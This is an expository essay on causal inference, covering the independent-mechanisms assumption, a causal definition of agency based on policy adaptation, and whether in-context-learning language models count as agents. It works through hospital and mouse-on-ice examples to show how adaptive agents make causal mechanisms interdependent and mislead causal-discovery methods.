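# Causal inference from data that agents help to produce

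## Causal models and the assumption of independent mechanisms

Causal inference is the study of how to learn from data what would happen if someone intervened in a system, for instance if a doctor raised a dose or a government changed a tax. Ordinary statistics describes how variables are associated when no one intervenes, and two variables can be associated even if neither affects the other. To infer effects from associations, researchers must make assumptions about the process that produced the data. One of these, the assumption of independent causal mechanisms (ICM), treats that process as a set of separate parts, each of which follows its own rule regardless of what happens to the others. The assumption describes weather stations well, but it is less accurate for people and for computer programs that learn by trial and error, because both adjust what they do to how the world responds.

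### A model with three variables

The standard formal tool is the structural causal model, whose present form owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For each variable such a model has an equation that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise term stands for everything the model leaves out. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, explain the idea on three abstract variables. A hospital makes their example easier to picture. For each patient let S be the severity of an illness, D the dose of a medicine and R a score for recovery, all of them distances from the average, and suppose that

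S := U₁,  D := S + U₂,  R := D − 3S + U₃

where the noise terms U are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Doctors, in other words, give sicker patients more medicine; each extra unit of medicine adds one point to recovery, and each extra unit of severity takes away three. The sign := marks an assignment. Severity sets the dose, and nobody could cure a patient by solving the second equation for S.

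Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph, here S → D, S → R and D → R. Provided that the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable:

P(S, D, R) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(R | S, D)

Each factor is a mechanism, the rule by which a variable gets its value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph). S has no parents in this model, so its mechanism is the distribution of severity among the patients.

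An intervention replaces a mechanism. Pearl's do-operator, written do(D = d), denotes the bluntest kind: somebody fixes the dose at d for every patient, whatever their condition. The equation for D gives way to D := d, the arrow from S to D disappears, and the other two equations stay as they were. The distribution of recovery is then

P(R | do(D = d)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(R | s, d)

(with an integral in place of the sum where severity is continuous), whereas among patients who merely happened to receive the dose d it is

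P(R | D = d) = Σₛ P(s | d) · P(R | s, d)

The only difference is in the weights, P(s) versus P(s | d), and it is enough to reverse the conclusion. Raising everybody's dose by one unit raises recovery by one point. In the records, however, patients who received one more unit were on average half a unit sicker, which lowered their recovery by a point and a half, so they ended up half a point lower. Anyone who mistook this association for the medicine's effect would stop giving it.

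Fixing the dose is a hard intervention because it cuts the variable off from its causes. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) defines a soft intervention as one that replaces a variable's mechanism but lets its causes still influence it. If doctors follow a new guideline to respond half as strongly to severity, the second equation becomes D := 0.5S + U₂ and the arrow from S to D remains. The medicine's effect is unchanged, but the slope of recovery on dose in the records moves from −0.5 to −0.2 because the doctors now dose differently.

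The equations can also be used to work out what would have happened to a single patient at a different dose. For example, if a patient with severity 1 and dose 2 had a recovery score of 0, the third equation gives U₃ = 1. With U₃ fixed at that value, a dose of 3 would have led to a score of 1. Statisticians call the score a patient would have at a given dose a potential outcome. Every patient has one for each possible dose, but the records contain only the one for the dose the patient received.

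### Working from records alone

In practice, the researcher has a table of patients but does not know the equations. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) sets out the usual conditions for estimating an effect from such a table. One of them, unconfoundedness, means that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome after accounting for the measured factors. Formally, the potential outcomes are independent of the treatment given the measured factors. In the hospital example, this condition holds only if the table records severity. It is the most disputed of the conditions because researchers generally cannot confirm it from observational data without further assumptions.

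Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving every treatment. If doctors never give a low dose to severe cases, even a very large set of records will not show how a low dose affects them. No interference means that one patient's outcome does not depend on what other patients receive. Vaccines violate this condition because people who take them also protect their neighbours.

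Faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies that they must be. It matters when researchers don't know the graph and hope to recover it from patterns of statistical independence. Effects that cancel violate this assumption. Suppose each unit of severity directly reduced recovery by one point instead of three. Then R = D − S + U₃, and since D = S + U₂, severity drops out, leaving R = U₂ + U₃. Severity would still affect recovery both directly and through the dose, but severity and recovery would be uncorrelated. Such an exact cancellation seems an unlikely coincidence unless someone chose the dose to produce it.

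### The two conditions of ICM

The new guideline in the hospital changed P(D | S) but did not change P(R | S, D). ICM generalizes this feature of the example to causal systems. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe the process that generates the data as consisting of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". No influence means that changing the mechanism of one variable does not change the mechanism of any other. No information means that knowing some of the mechanisms reveals nothing about the rest. Both conditions apply only to mechanisms, so the variables can still depend strongly on one another. In the hospital, severity, dose and recovery are all correlated, although the three mechanisms can be entirely independent.

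The standard example compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where A is a station's altitude and T is its average annual temperature. The distribution of altitudes, P(A), will probably differ between the two countries, but the relation of temperature to altitude, P(T | A), stays much the same because the same physics produces it in both. Factoring the joint distribution against the causal direction, into P(T) and P(A | T), gives no component that carries over in this way.

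*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) includes real data of this kind from German weather stations at altitudes from 0 to 2,960 metres, and gives the fall in temperature as roughly one degree per hundred metres. Altitude clearly affects temperature and not the reverse, since a thermometer carried up in a balloon will show a lower temperature, whereas heating a place does not lower its altitude. Even here the separation is imperfect. The German mountains all lie in the south, far from the sea, so a P(T | A) estimated from these stations reflects some geography as well as physics, and should shift a little from country to country.

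An experiment on the no-influence condition is easy to picture, but the no-information condition is harder to define, because a mechanism is a fixed rule and independence ordinarily applies to quantities that vary. This difficulty can be avoided when there are several data sources, such as many hospitals, each with its own dosing rule and its own relation between dose and recovery. Karlsson and Krijthe treat the parameters of these mechanisms as random draws, α for the treatment and β for the outcome, so that ICM becomes the statement P(α, β) = P(α) · P(β). Knowing how a hospital doses its patients then does not help predict how they respond.

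For a single system, we need the algorithmic version of the condition. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If two mechanisms are written as strings x and y, their algorithmic mutual information is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the number of bits saved by compressing them together instead of separately. The mechanisms count as independent if this quantity is zero, up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025) use this version in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* and admit the drawback that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed.

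Practical methods therefore need substitutes, and several exist. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes the principle as informal and lists some of the ways researchers have made it precise. One version requires the distribution of the cause to be uncorrelated with the logarithmic slope of the function that maps cause to effect. If one formal version fails, the others may still hold.

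ICM is often accompanied by the sparse mechanism shift assumption. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesize that when a distribution changes a little, say from one hospital to the next, usually only a few of the mechanisms have changed. This does not follow from ICM, since all the mechanisms could change at once, independently of one another. But researchers who compare data sources have good reason to want the assumption to hold. If every mechanism changed between every pair of sources, or none ever did, ICM would hold trivially and, as Reddy and Balasubramanian point out, the comparison would reveal nothing about the underlying mechanisms.

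### What researchers use ICM for

The calculation of effects already depends on the no-influence condition. The formula for do(D = d) kept P(S) and P(R | S, D) as they were before the intervention, a step that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen trace to ICM. Without this condition, records from before an intervention would be a poor guide to what happens after it.

ICM can also help identify which of two variables causes the other, which their correlation alone cannot do. Suppose that X causes Y through an increasing function f, and that the shape of f is unrelated to the distribution of X. Where f is flat, it maps a wide range of X to a narrow range of Y, so values of Y concentrate there. The distribution of Y therefore depends on the shape of f, while the distribution of X does not. A researcher can test both directions and choose as the cause the variable whose distribution looks unrelated to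 the function that maps it to the other. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) starts from the same asymmetry, in both its statistical and algorithmic forms.

The asymmetry implies a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning, which tries to improve a predictor with unlabelled examples. These examples give information only about the distribution of the inputs. ICM implies that this information is useless for predicting effect from cause but may help in predicting cause from effect. According to Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, a meta-analysis of published benchmark studies supported this prediction. This is stronger evidence than the altitude example because a claim about mechanisms led to a prediction about how well learning methods perform.

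A mechanism that stays the same can also be used in a new place. Someone who has learned P(T | A) from Austrian stations can reuse it in Switzerland and need only learn the new distribution of altitudes. Similar reasoning guides representation learning, in which a system must find useful variables in raw data such as images. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) holds that a causal representation should consist of independent mechanisms and remain reliable when the distribution shifts.

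Finally, ICM supports tests for hidden confounding. An unmeasured common cause can make independent mechanisms look related across data sources, so Karlsson and Krijthe treat dependence between the estimated mechanisms as evidence that the conditions for estimating causal effects do not hold. They acknowledge that the result does not show which of their assumptions has failed. If the mechanisms actually depend on one another, the test may give a positive result even without a confounder.

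### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns from rewards how to act. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls the program an agent and the world outside it the environment. At each step t, the agent observes the environment's state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ. It receives a reward R(sₜ, aₜ), a number that measures how good the action was in that state, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. Training is the period when the agent changes its policy based on experience. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Many systems store these records in a replay buffer and continue learning from them.

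In causal terms, the policy, P(action | state), is the mechanism that produces the action, and the environment's rule is the mechanism that produces the next state. Because training fits an agent's policy to the mechanisms around it, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, limit ICM and the methods based on it to systems in which no agent helps to generate the data. They name sociological data and the data that reinforcement learning agents produce during training as likely cases where the assumption fails.

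## What counts as an agent in a causal model

An ordinary causal graph cannot express what makes something an agent. Its arrows connect variables such as dose and recovery, but not the rules that produce their values. If a medicine becomes stronger and doctors respond by prescribing less of it, the rule that sets the dose has changed because the rule that determines recovery did, and no arrow between severity, dose and recovery shows this.

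### Mechanisms as variables

A mechanised causal model includes the rules in the graph. Kenton and colleagues start with a structural causal model and give each variable V a mechanism variable Ṽ, whose value is the rule by which V depends on its parents. They call the original variables object-level variables. In the hospital, the value of D̃ is the dosing rule, which the new guideline changes. An arrow runs from each mechanism variable to its object-level variable, because the rule helps to determine that variable's value.

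Arrows may also run from one mechanism variable to another. The statistician Philip Dawid drew a similar graph in 2002, with a parameter variable for each ordinary variable, but he set aside possible links among the parameters. A graph without these links expresses ICM's no-influence condition, so each link that Kenton and colleagues add violates it.

The object-level arrows must not form a loop, but the mechanism arrows may, as when two competing firms each adapt their pricing rule to the other's. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) first solve a system of equations for the mechanism variables. Each solution fixes all the rules and so yields an ordinary causal model of the object-level variables. There may be several solutions, just as a game may have several equilibria, but Kenton and colleagues assume exactly one.

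Kenton and colleagues use the example of a program that repeatedly picks a slot machine, X, and receives a payout, U, to explain how one rule can cause another. The machines' payout rule affects the first payout, which affects the program's rule for choosing in the second round. If we omit the first choice and payout from the graph and merge the two rounds' mechanism variables, this influence becomes a single arrow, Ũ → X̃. The arrow points from the mechanism of an effect to the mechanism of its cause, although each cause in the original sequence came before its effect.

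Repetition also gives a meaning to interventions on a rule. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, which means changing a rule in every round, so that the program can learn about the change. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable in a single round after learning has settled, when the program can no longer adapt.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The idea is that agents act for reasons. For example, a firm charges a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, and it would charge a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

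Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is D → X → U, and the three mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule D̃, the slipperiness X̃ (the value of p) and the cheese's placement Ũ (the value of q).

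If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways: it goes right and the cheese is there, or it slips left and the cheese happens to be on the left. The expected utilities of the two choices are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so the best rule is to go right. Now suppose that somebody moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1. Going right pays 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and going left pays 0.70. A mouse that has had the chance to discover the change will go left, which means that there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. The ice matters in the same way. With the cheese back at q = 0.9 and the floor so treacherous that p = 0.25, the mouse usually slides away from the side it chose, and it does best to choose left. This gives the arrow X̃ → D̃.

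For any p and q, the advantage of going right over going left is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the original set-up. The product changes sign when either p or q crosses one half, and keeps its sign when both do. If the cheese moves and the ice changes at the same time, the mouse should go right as before. A small change also leaves the choice alone: with q = 0.6, going right still pays 0.55 against 0.45. An experimenter who tried only small changes, or only this particular pair of large ones, would see no adaptation and might conclude that the mouse is not an agent. What makes it one is that some change in the consequences of its actions would alter its rule.

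The mouse must also be able to learn of the change. If we move the cheese once, out of the mouse's sight, the mouse will go right and usually miss it. We can't tell from that failure whether the mouse is an agent, because an agent can only adapt to changes it has had a chance to learn about.

### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug designed by an engineer. Kenton and colleagues do not count the rock as an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas an engineer would design a larger plug. This case is difficult for any definition based only on what a system actually does, because the rock and the engineer both succeed in blocking the actual pipe.

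A thermostat is harder to classify because its output does respond to the world. If it switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, the heater runs more in cold weather, but the rule stays the same. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on in a cold room and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its rule does not adapt to what the device does. But its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

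They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Once training ends, the frozen policy will not adapt if the effects of its actions change, so the policy alone is generally not an agent.

A variation on the mouse example shows why a frozen policy can look like an agent. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese before it moves. At p = 0.75, the best rule is to head for the cheese, which succeeds three times in four wherever the cheese is. A frozen program with this rule turns left when the cheese is on the left, and an observer might mistake this for adaptation. But the rule hasn't changed, because it already covers both positions. To distinguish the frozen program from an agent, the observer has to see what happens when the ice changes. At p = 0.25, the frozen program still heads for the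 cheese and reaches it one time in four, while a program trained on the new ice would head the other way and reach it three times in four.

Some readers have objected to including the creation process. In a reply to Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov points out that most readers think of an agent as a physical thing, and that a thermostat plus its design history is a strange thing. Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, doubts that one can objectively decide what counts as a policy in a physical system, and asks whether a spinal reflex is one. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, answers that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. It inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He would like to separate such cases from "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, but says his thoughts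 on this are only half developed.

The objection about physical things seems less serious to me than Carey's, because the mathematics doesn't require an agent to be a compact object.

Carey's question is more fundamental. If everything shaped by design or evolution inherits agency, a hammer has some too, and it becomes more useful to ask which process adapts the rule and how quickly. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept that adaptation comes in degrees. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may need many generations to evolve warmer fur. They propose measuring how quickly something adapts by changing mechanisms over different timescales.

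### Language models with fixed weights

Large language models, programs trained to predict text, complicate the conclusion about frozen policies. Their weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed once the model is in use. But a model's output also depends on its context, the text it is given as input, which can include a record of its earlier attempts. *Memento-Skills* describes a system that adapts only by updating an external memory of skills, while its weights never change.

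*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent designed to keep learning in use without being retrained. *Zeva* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. After each movement, the system records what it saw, what it did and what changed, and a policy with fixed parameters uses these records to choose the next movement.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the policy of such a system as

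π_θ(action | q, Cₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, q for the description of the task and Cₜ for the context at attempt t. There are two ways to read this formula. If the context is an observation, like the cheese that the mouse sees, then the rule that maps observations to actions never changes and the system is not an agent. If the context is part of the rule, the rule changes with every attempt even though θ does not, and the system may well be an agent.

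The slot machine example supports the second reading. Its object-level variables belong to a single round, and whatever the program carries over from earlier rounds is part of its mechanism, whether stored in weights or in text. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) likewise treats context and weights as two channels through which an agent can adapt to its environment. A language model that keeps its record from one attempt to the next can therefore meet the definition even if its weights are frozen. If an operator clears the context after every attempt, nothing carries over, and Kenton and colleagues' verdict still holds.

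Even this division fails when an agent adapts within one attempt. Leventov objects that agents capable of reflection, including humans, can switch policy after a single event. For example, if a language model reads halfway through a task that a command now does the opposite of what it did before, it might act on this immediately. To represent that, the graph would need an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable, and mechanised models in Kenton and colleagues' sense have no such arrows.

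Experiments can test whether language models really adapt to consequences in this way. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each response, then showed them all their earlier responses with the scores. The responses improved as the record grew, and Song and colleagues concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning in context. But a model might improve simply because it has more examples to imitate.

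Kwon and colleagues tested this by changing the scores a model saw. The model wrote programs, and each one was added to its context. In some runs the program appeared with its true score, the share of tests it passed. In others the score was inverted, random or missing. In all four conditions the model did better than it did without any record of earlier programs, and its results with inverted scores were closer to those with true scores than to those without a record. In a second experiment, six models saw the same earlier programs with different scores attached. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 showed an improvement that depended on true scores, while 133 improved regardless of the scores and 213 did not improve.

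Inverting the scores is a similar test to moving the cheese. A system that pursued high scores should have started to write worse programs, and these models mostly did not. This is good evidence that they were not agents with respect to the score, but they may have had some other goal. The prompt still described the problem, so a model that was trying to solve it would have been right to ignore a misleading score. Shuffled and corrupted records helped about as much as real ones, which is stronger evidence against agency because it suggests that the models learned little from the record about the effects of their actions. However, the six models were small or mid-sized and saw only raw records, whereas many systems first turn their experience into written lessons. Under the definition, a language model with fixed weights can be an agent, but a given system counts as one only if it adapts when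 the effects of its actions change.

### Goals that explain too much

In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat something as an agent when it is useful to understand its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Kenton and colleagues say that their adaptation definition can be read either as an elaboration of this idea or as an alternative to it. The definition and the stance differ on a thermostat in ordinary use. Saying that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees is convenient, and it predicts the thermostat's behaviour well as long as the thermostat controls a heater. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the same description predicts that the thermostat will not switch the cooler on in a cold room, but it does. Under the adaptation definition, this failure means that the thermostat is not an agent, whereas someone who takes the intentional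 stance can reply that coolers are rare and the description is still useful.

Some goal will fit any behaviour, so what counts as an agent depends heavily on whether describing it as having a goal is useful. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say that doing so is its goal, just as we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill.

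Jørgensen and colleagues formally define a mechanism variable as an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if its value meets that standard whatever values the other mechanisms take. Their main standard is best response, which only policies with the highest expected utility meet. If the utility function is constant, every policy has the same expected utility, so every policy is a best response. Every variable in every model is then an agent, including the rock in the pipe and the altitude of a weather station. Describing them this way leads to no false predictions because it leads to no substantive predictions.

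To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given its object-level parents, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse is a non-trivial agent because it goes right when q = 0.9 and left when q = 0.1. The rock is not, and neither is a mouse that always goes right, even though we could credit that mouse with a utility function that rewards going right.

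This condition excludes things that never change, but it still counts as agents some things that change for no purpose. Suppose that heavy traffic wears ruts into a road, so that the same amount of rain leaves more puddles. If a model has variables for traffic, rain and puddles but not for the state of the road, the mechanism of the puddles responds to the mechanism of the traffic. The puddles are then a non-trivial agent if we give them a constant utility function. The formal test that Kenton and colleagues use is stricter. It requires that the response would stop if the variable had no effect on anything else. A mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese if its choice made no difference to where it ended up. The puddles would still respond to traffic even if they affected nothing, so they are not an agent.

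### The choice of variables

All these verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. If we drop X and U from the mouse's graph, only its choice is left, and it has nothing to adapt to. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint B, a workshop builds the thermometer T from it, and C records whether the readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint would change if the temperature scale changed, so B is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the model omits B, the thermometer itself is what would change with the scale, so T becomes the decision. If it omits C instead, the designer chose the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, which now looks like the goal.

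The three models don't contradict one another. When B is missing, T̃ stands for how thermometers turn out overall rather than how the workshop follows a blueprint, and how they turn out does depend on the designer. In all three models, somebody is adapting something for a purpose. Zachary Kenton, the paper's lead author, expects that, more generally, merging variables will rarely hide the presence of agency, though it may change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. He says he has no results on this yet.

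Abel and colleagues argue, more radically, that each of the properties that make a system an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that they consider arbitrary. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The boundary around a person with a stick may or may not include the stick. A policy that maps states to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping itself must change. The same ambiguity arose for the language model's context.

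Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. It does show that the question "is this an agent?" is incomplete without a reference frame, but it is less convincing that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Once we have chosen the variables, the interventions and how long to wait for a response, whether the policy adapts is a matter of fact. The purpose of the inquiry often guides these choices too. For example, someone who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a new cooler next week does not need a frame that includes the thermostat's designers.

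A table of records already settles much of the frame for the person analyzing it. Records from a single thermostat contain no adaptation, even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler halfway through, because nobody had the time and information to fit the thermostat's rule to the new device. Records from a thousand buildings, some with heaters and some with coolers, do contain adaptation. Those thermostats are just as rigid, but an engineer in each building chose one to suit the device.

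## Why an agent makes mechanisms depend on one another

The match between thermostats and devices in those thousand buildings violates ICM, and Kenton and colleagues argue that ICM is violated whenever agents help to produce the data. How much their argument rules out depends on which mechanisms the agent has reason to respond to.

### From good choices to linked mechanisms

An agent's best policy depends on how the world responds to its actions. A mechanism is strategically relevant to a decision if changing the mechanism can change which policy is best. The slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese are both strategically relevant to the mouse's choice.

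If a relevant mechanism changes enough to make a different policy best, an agent that learns of the change will adopt that policy. Changing one mechanism has then changed another, which the no-influence condition rules out. The influence runs only one way here. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, but training the mouse to go left doesn't move the cheese.

By contrast, each mechanism gives information about the other. Suppose there are many rooms with the same ice (p = 0.75), and the cheese is mostly on the right in half of them (q = 0.9) and mostly on the left in the other half (q = 0.1). Each room has a mouse that has learned where the cheese tends to be and takes the better side nine times in ten. If a visitor sees a mouse go right once, the odds are nine to one that the cheese in that room is mostly on the right. After three moves to the right, the odds are 729 to one. The mouse's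 rule therefore gives information about where the cheese tends to be, and the no-information condition fails.

This failure is harder to see when two relevant mechanisms vary. Suppose p is also either 0.75 or 0.25, with equal chances and independently of q. The mouse now favours the right when p and q are both above or both below one half. Its rule alone does not reveal where the cheese usually is, because half of the mice that favour the right live in rooms where the cheese is mostly on the left. But someone who knows both the rule and the ice can work it out. Kenton and colleagues state the no-information condition for pairs of mechanisms. Every pair in this example satisfies the condition, which fails only when we consider all three mechanisms together.

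The algorithmic version of the condition applies to a single system. A route of 100 left-or-right turns through a large random maze takes about 100 bits to write down on its own. Given a map of the maze, a short search program can print the route, so compressing the map and the route together saves nearly all of those bits.

Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that agents choose the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation, that they can learn of changes in mechanisms, and that they don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. Real agents are less reliable, but the argument can still hold under weaker assumptions, as long as the agents learn. For example, a mouse that picks the worse side one time in ten still has a rule that depends on the cheese.

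### Which mechanisms are relevant

In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published s-reachability, a graphical test for strategic relevance. They used it to find which other decisions matter to a player in a game. Kenton and colleagues apply it to every variable in the graph.

To test whether the mechanism of a variable V is relevant to a decision D, add a new variable V̂ with a single arrow into V. It stands for a change in V's mechanism. Then treat D as known, along with everything the agent observes before deciding, since the agent can choose separately for each observation. V is s-reachable from D if an open path still connects V̂ to an outcome that the agent cares about and that D can affect. In symbols, the condition is

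V̂ ⊥̸ U_D | D, Pa_D

where U_D stands for those outcomes, Pa_D for what the agent observes, and ⊥̸ for "connected by an open path".

A known variable normally blocks any path that runs through it. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point to, as in A → W ← B. Such a path is open only if W, or something that W affects, is known. For example, if either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn and we know the lawn is wet, learning whether it rained helps us infer whether the sprinkler was on.

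In the mouse's graph, D → X → U, the path X̂ → X → U is open because the mouse chooses without knowing where it will end up. The path Û → U is also open. Both mechanisms are therefore relevant, as the calculation with p and q showed.

The hospital gives a different result. Suppose the doctors see how severe each case is and want the best recovery, and too much medicine does harm, so each degree of severity has its own best dose. The paths from Ŝ to recovery all run through S, which the doctors know, so they are blocked. An epidemic that fills the hospital with severe cases changes P(S) but gives the doctors no reason to change their rule, whereas a stronger medicine does give them a reason, because it changes P(R | S, D). If the doctors couldn't observe severity and had to give everyone the same dose, the path Ŝ → S → R would be open and the mix of patients would affect which dose was best.

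The test therefore supports a narrower claim than Kenton and colleagues make. The doctors' choices create no dependence between the mix of patients and either the dosing rule or the medicine's effect, even though an agent produced every dose in the records.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, also point out that models of strategic behaviour break ICM. In one of their examples, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm then sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to hire. Hiring a hard worker earns the firm 3, hiring a lazy one costs it 2, and rejecting a hard worker costs it 1. Let h be the share of hard workers. If both kinds of worker make the same choice about university, the degree tells the firm nothing, and hiring pays when

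3h − 2(1 − h) > −h

which means when h is greater than one third. The distribution of temperament is therefore relevant to the firm's policy.

The workers' policy is relevant too, because a degree is stronger evidence of temperament if only hard workers get one. In the graph, the arrows from the workers' policy and from temperament meet at the degree. The firm knows whether the worker has a degree, which opens the path from the workers' policy through the degree to temperament, and on to the firm's payoff.

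The workers' own payoffs are not directly relevant to the firm, because they make no difference to it once we hold the workers' policy fixed. But a change in those payoffs could alter who goes to university, which would give the firm reason to change whom it hires. So a mechanism that fails the s-reachability test for a policy can still influence that policy through another agent's policy. To be sure that a policy is independent of a mechanism, we must check that no chain of arrows between mechanisms leads from that mechanism to the policy.

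Whether a mechanism is relevant to a policy can also depend on the standard of rationality. Workers know their own temperament, so by s-reachability the share of hard workers is irrelevant to their policy. Hammond and colleagues show that it becomes relevant if we require only that a policy have the highest expected utility. If nobody is lazy, every plan for what lazy workers should do has the same expected utility, so more policies count as best. S-reachability avoids this by also requiring sensible choices in situations that never arise.

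An open path means only that some change in the mechanism would alter the best policy. If the data contain only small changes, the mechanisms may look independent even though an agent is present.

### Getting cause and effect backwards

If the mechanisms depend on one another, methods built on ICM can give wrong results. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, propose a method that compares data sources to find the direction of causation. For each candidate graph, it splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable and counts the factors that differ between each pair of sources. It then selects the graph with the fewest changes. For two variables, Perry and colleagues prove that this identifies the true direction if only one of the two mechanisms has changed.

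To see what an agent does to this method, suppose that the records contain only the mouse's choice D and its success U, with U = 1 if it gets the cheese. The ice stays at p = 0.75, and the mouse takes the better side 90% of the time. One data source comes from before somebody moves the cheese (q = 0.9), and the other from afterwards (q = 0.1). Before the move, the mouse's rate of success is

P(U = 1) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

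If the mouse adapts, it goes left 90% of the time and succeeds on 70% of those runs, so its success rate is again 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it doesn't adapt, the rate falls to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34.

| | Cheese mostly right | Cheese mostly left, mouse adapts | Cheese mostly left, mouse does not adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(D = right) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| P(U = 1 \| D = right) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
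| P(U = 1 \| D = left) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| P(U = 1) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| P(D = right \| U = 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| P(D = right \| U = 0) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

The true graph, D → U, has the factors P(D) and P(U | D), and both change when the mouse adapts. The reversed graph, U → D, has the factors P(U) and P(D | U), and only P(D | U) changes. A researcher who prefers the graph in which fewer factors change will wrongly conclude that getting the cheese causes the mouse to choose a side. When the mouse doesn't adapt, only P(U | D) changes in the true graph, while both factors change in the reversed one, so the researcher gets the right answer.

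Two of the method's assumptions fail here, sparsity and faithfulness. Sparsity fails because both mechanisms changed at once. That alone would have produced only a tie, since both factors of the reversed graph would normally have changed as well. Faithfulness fails because moving the cheese lowers the mouse's success and the mouse's response raises it again by the same amount. P(U) therefore stays exactly the same, which turns the tie into an error.

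An approximate cancellation can also mislead the researcher. If the cheese moves to q = 0.2, the adapted mouse succeeds 62% of the time. With unlimited data, the researcher would detect the drop from 66% and find a tie. With 500 runs from each source, the default in Perry and colleagues' simulations, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the drop about three times in four.

More data sources don't help either. Perry and colleagues prove that the chance of finding the true graph approaches certainty as the number of sources grows, but the proof uses ICM. Suppose that each mechanism differs between two sources with probability one half. If the mechanisms vary independently, the payoff rule changes while the choice rule stays the same in a quarter of pairs, and those pairs reveal the direction. Twenty sources form ten separate pairs, and the theorem then guarantees the right answer with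 a probability of at least

1 − 2 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

When the mice adapt, the choice rule changes whenever the payoff rule does, so no two sources differ in the payoff rule alone. If the cheese is mostly on the right in ten of the twenty sources and mostly on the left in the other ten, 100 pairs of sources differ. The true graph then scores 200 changes and the reversed graph scores 100, so the extra sources make the researcher more confident in the wrong graph.

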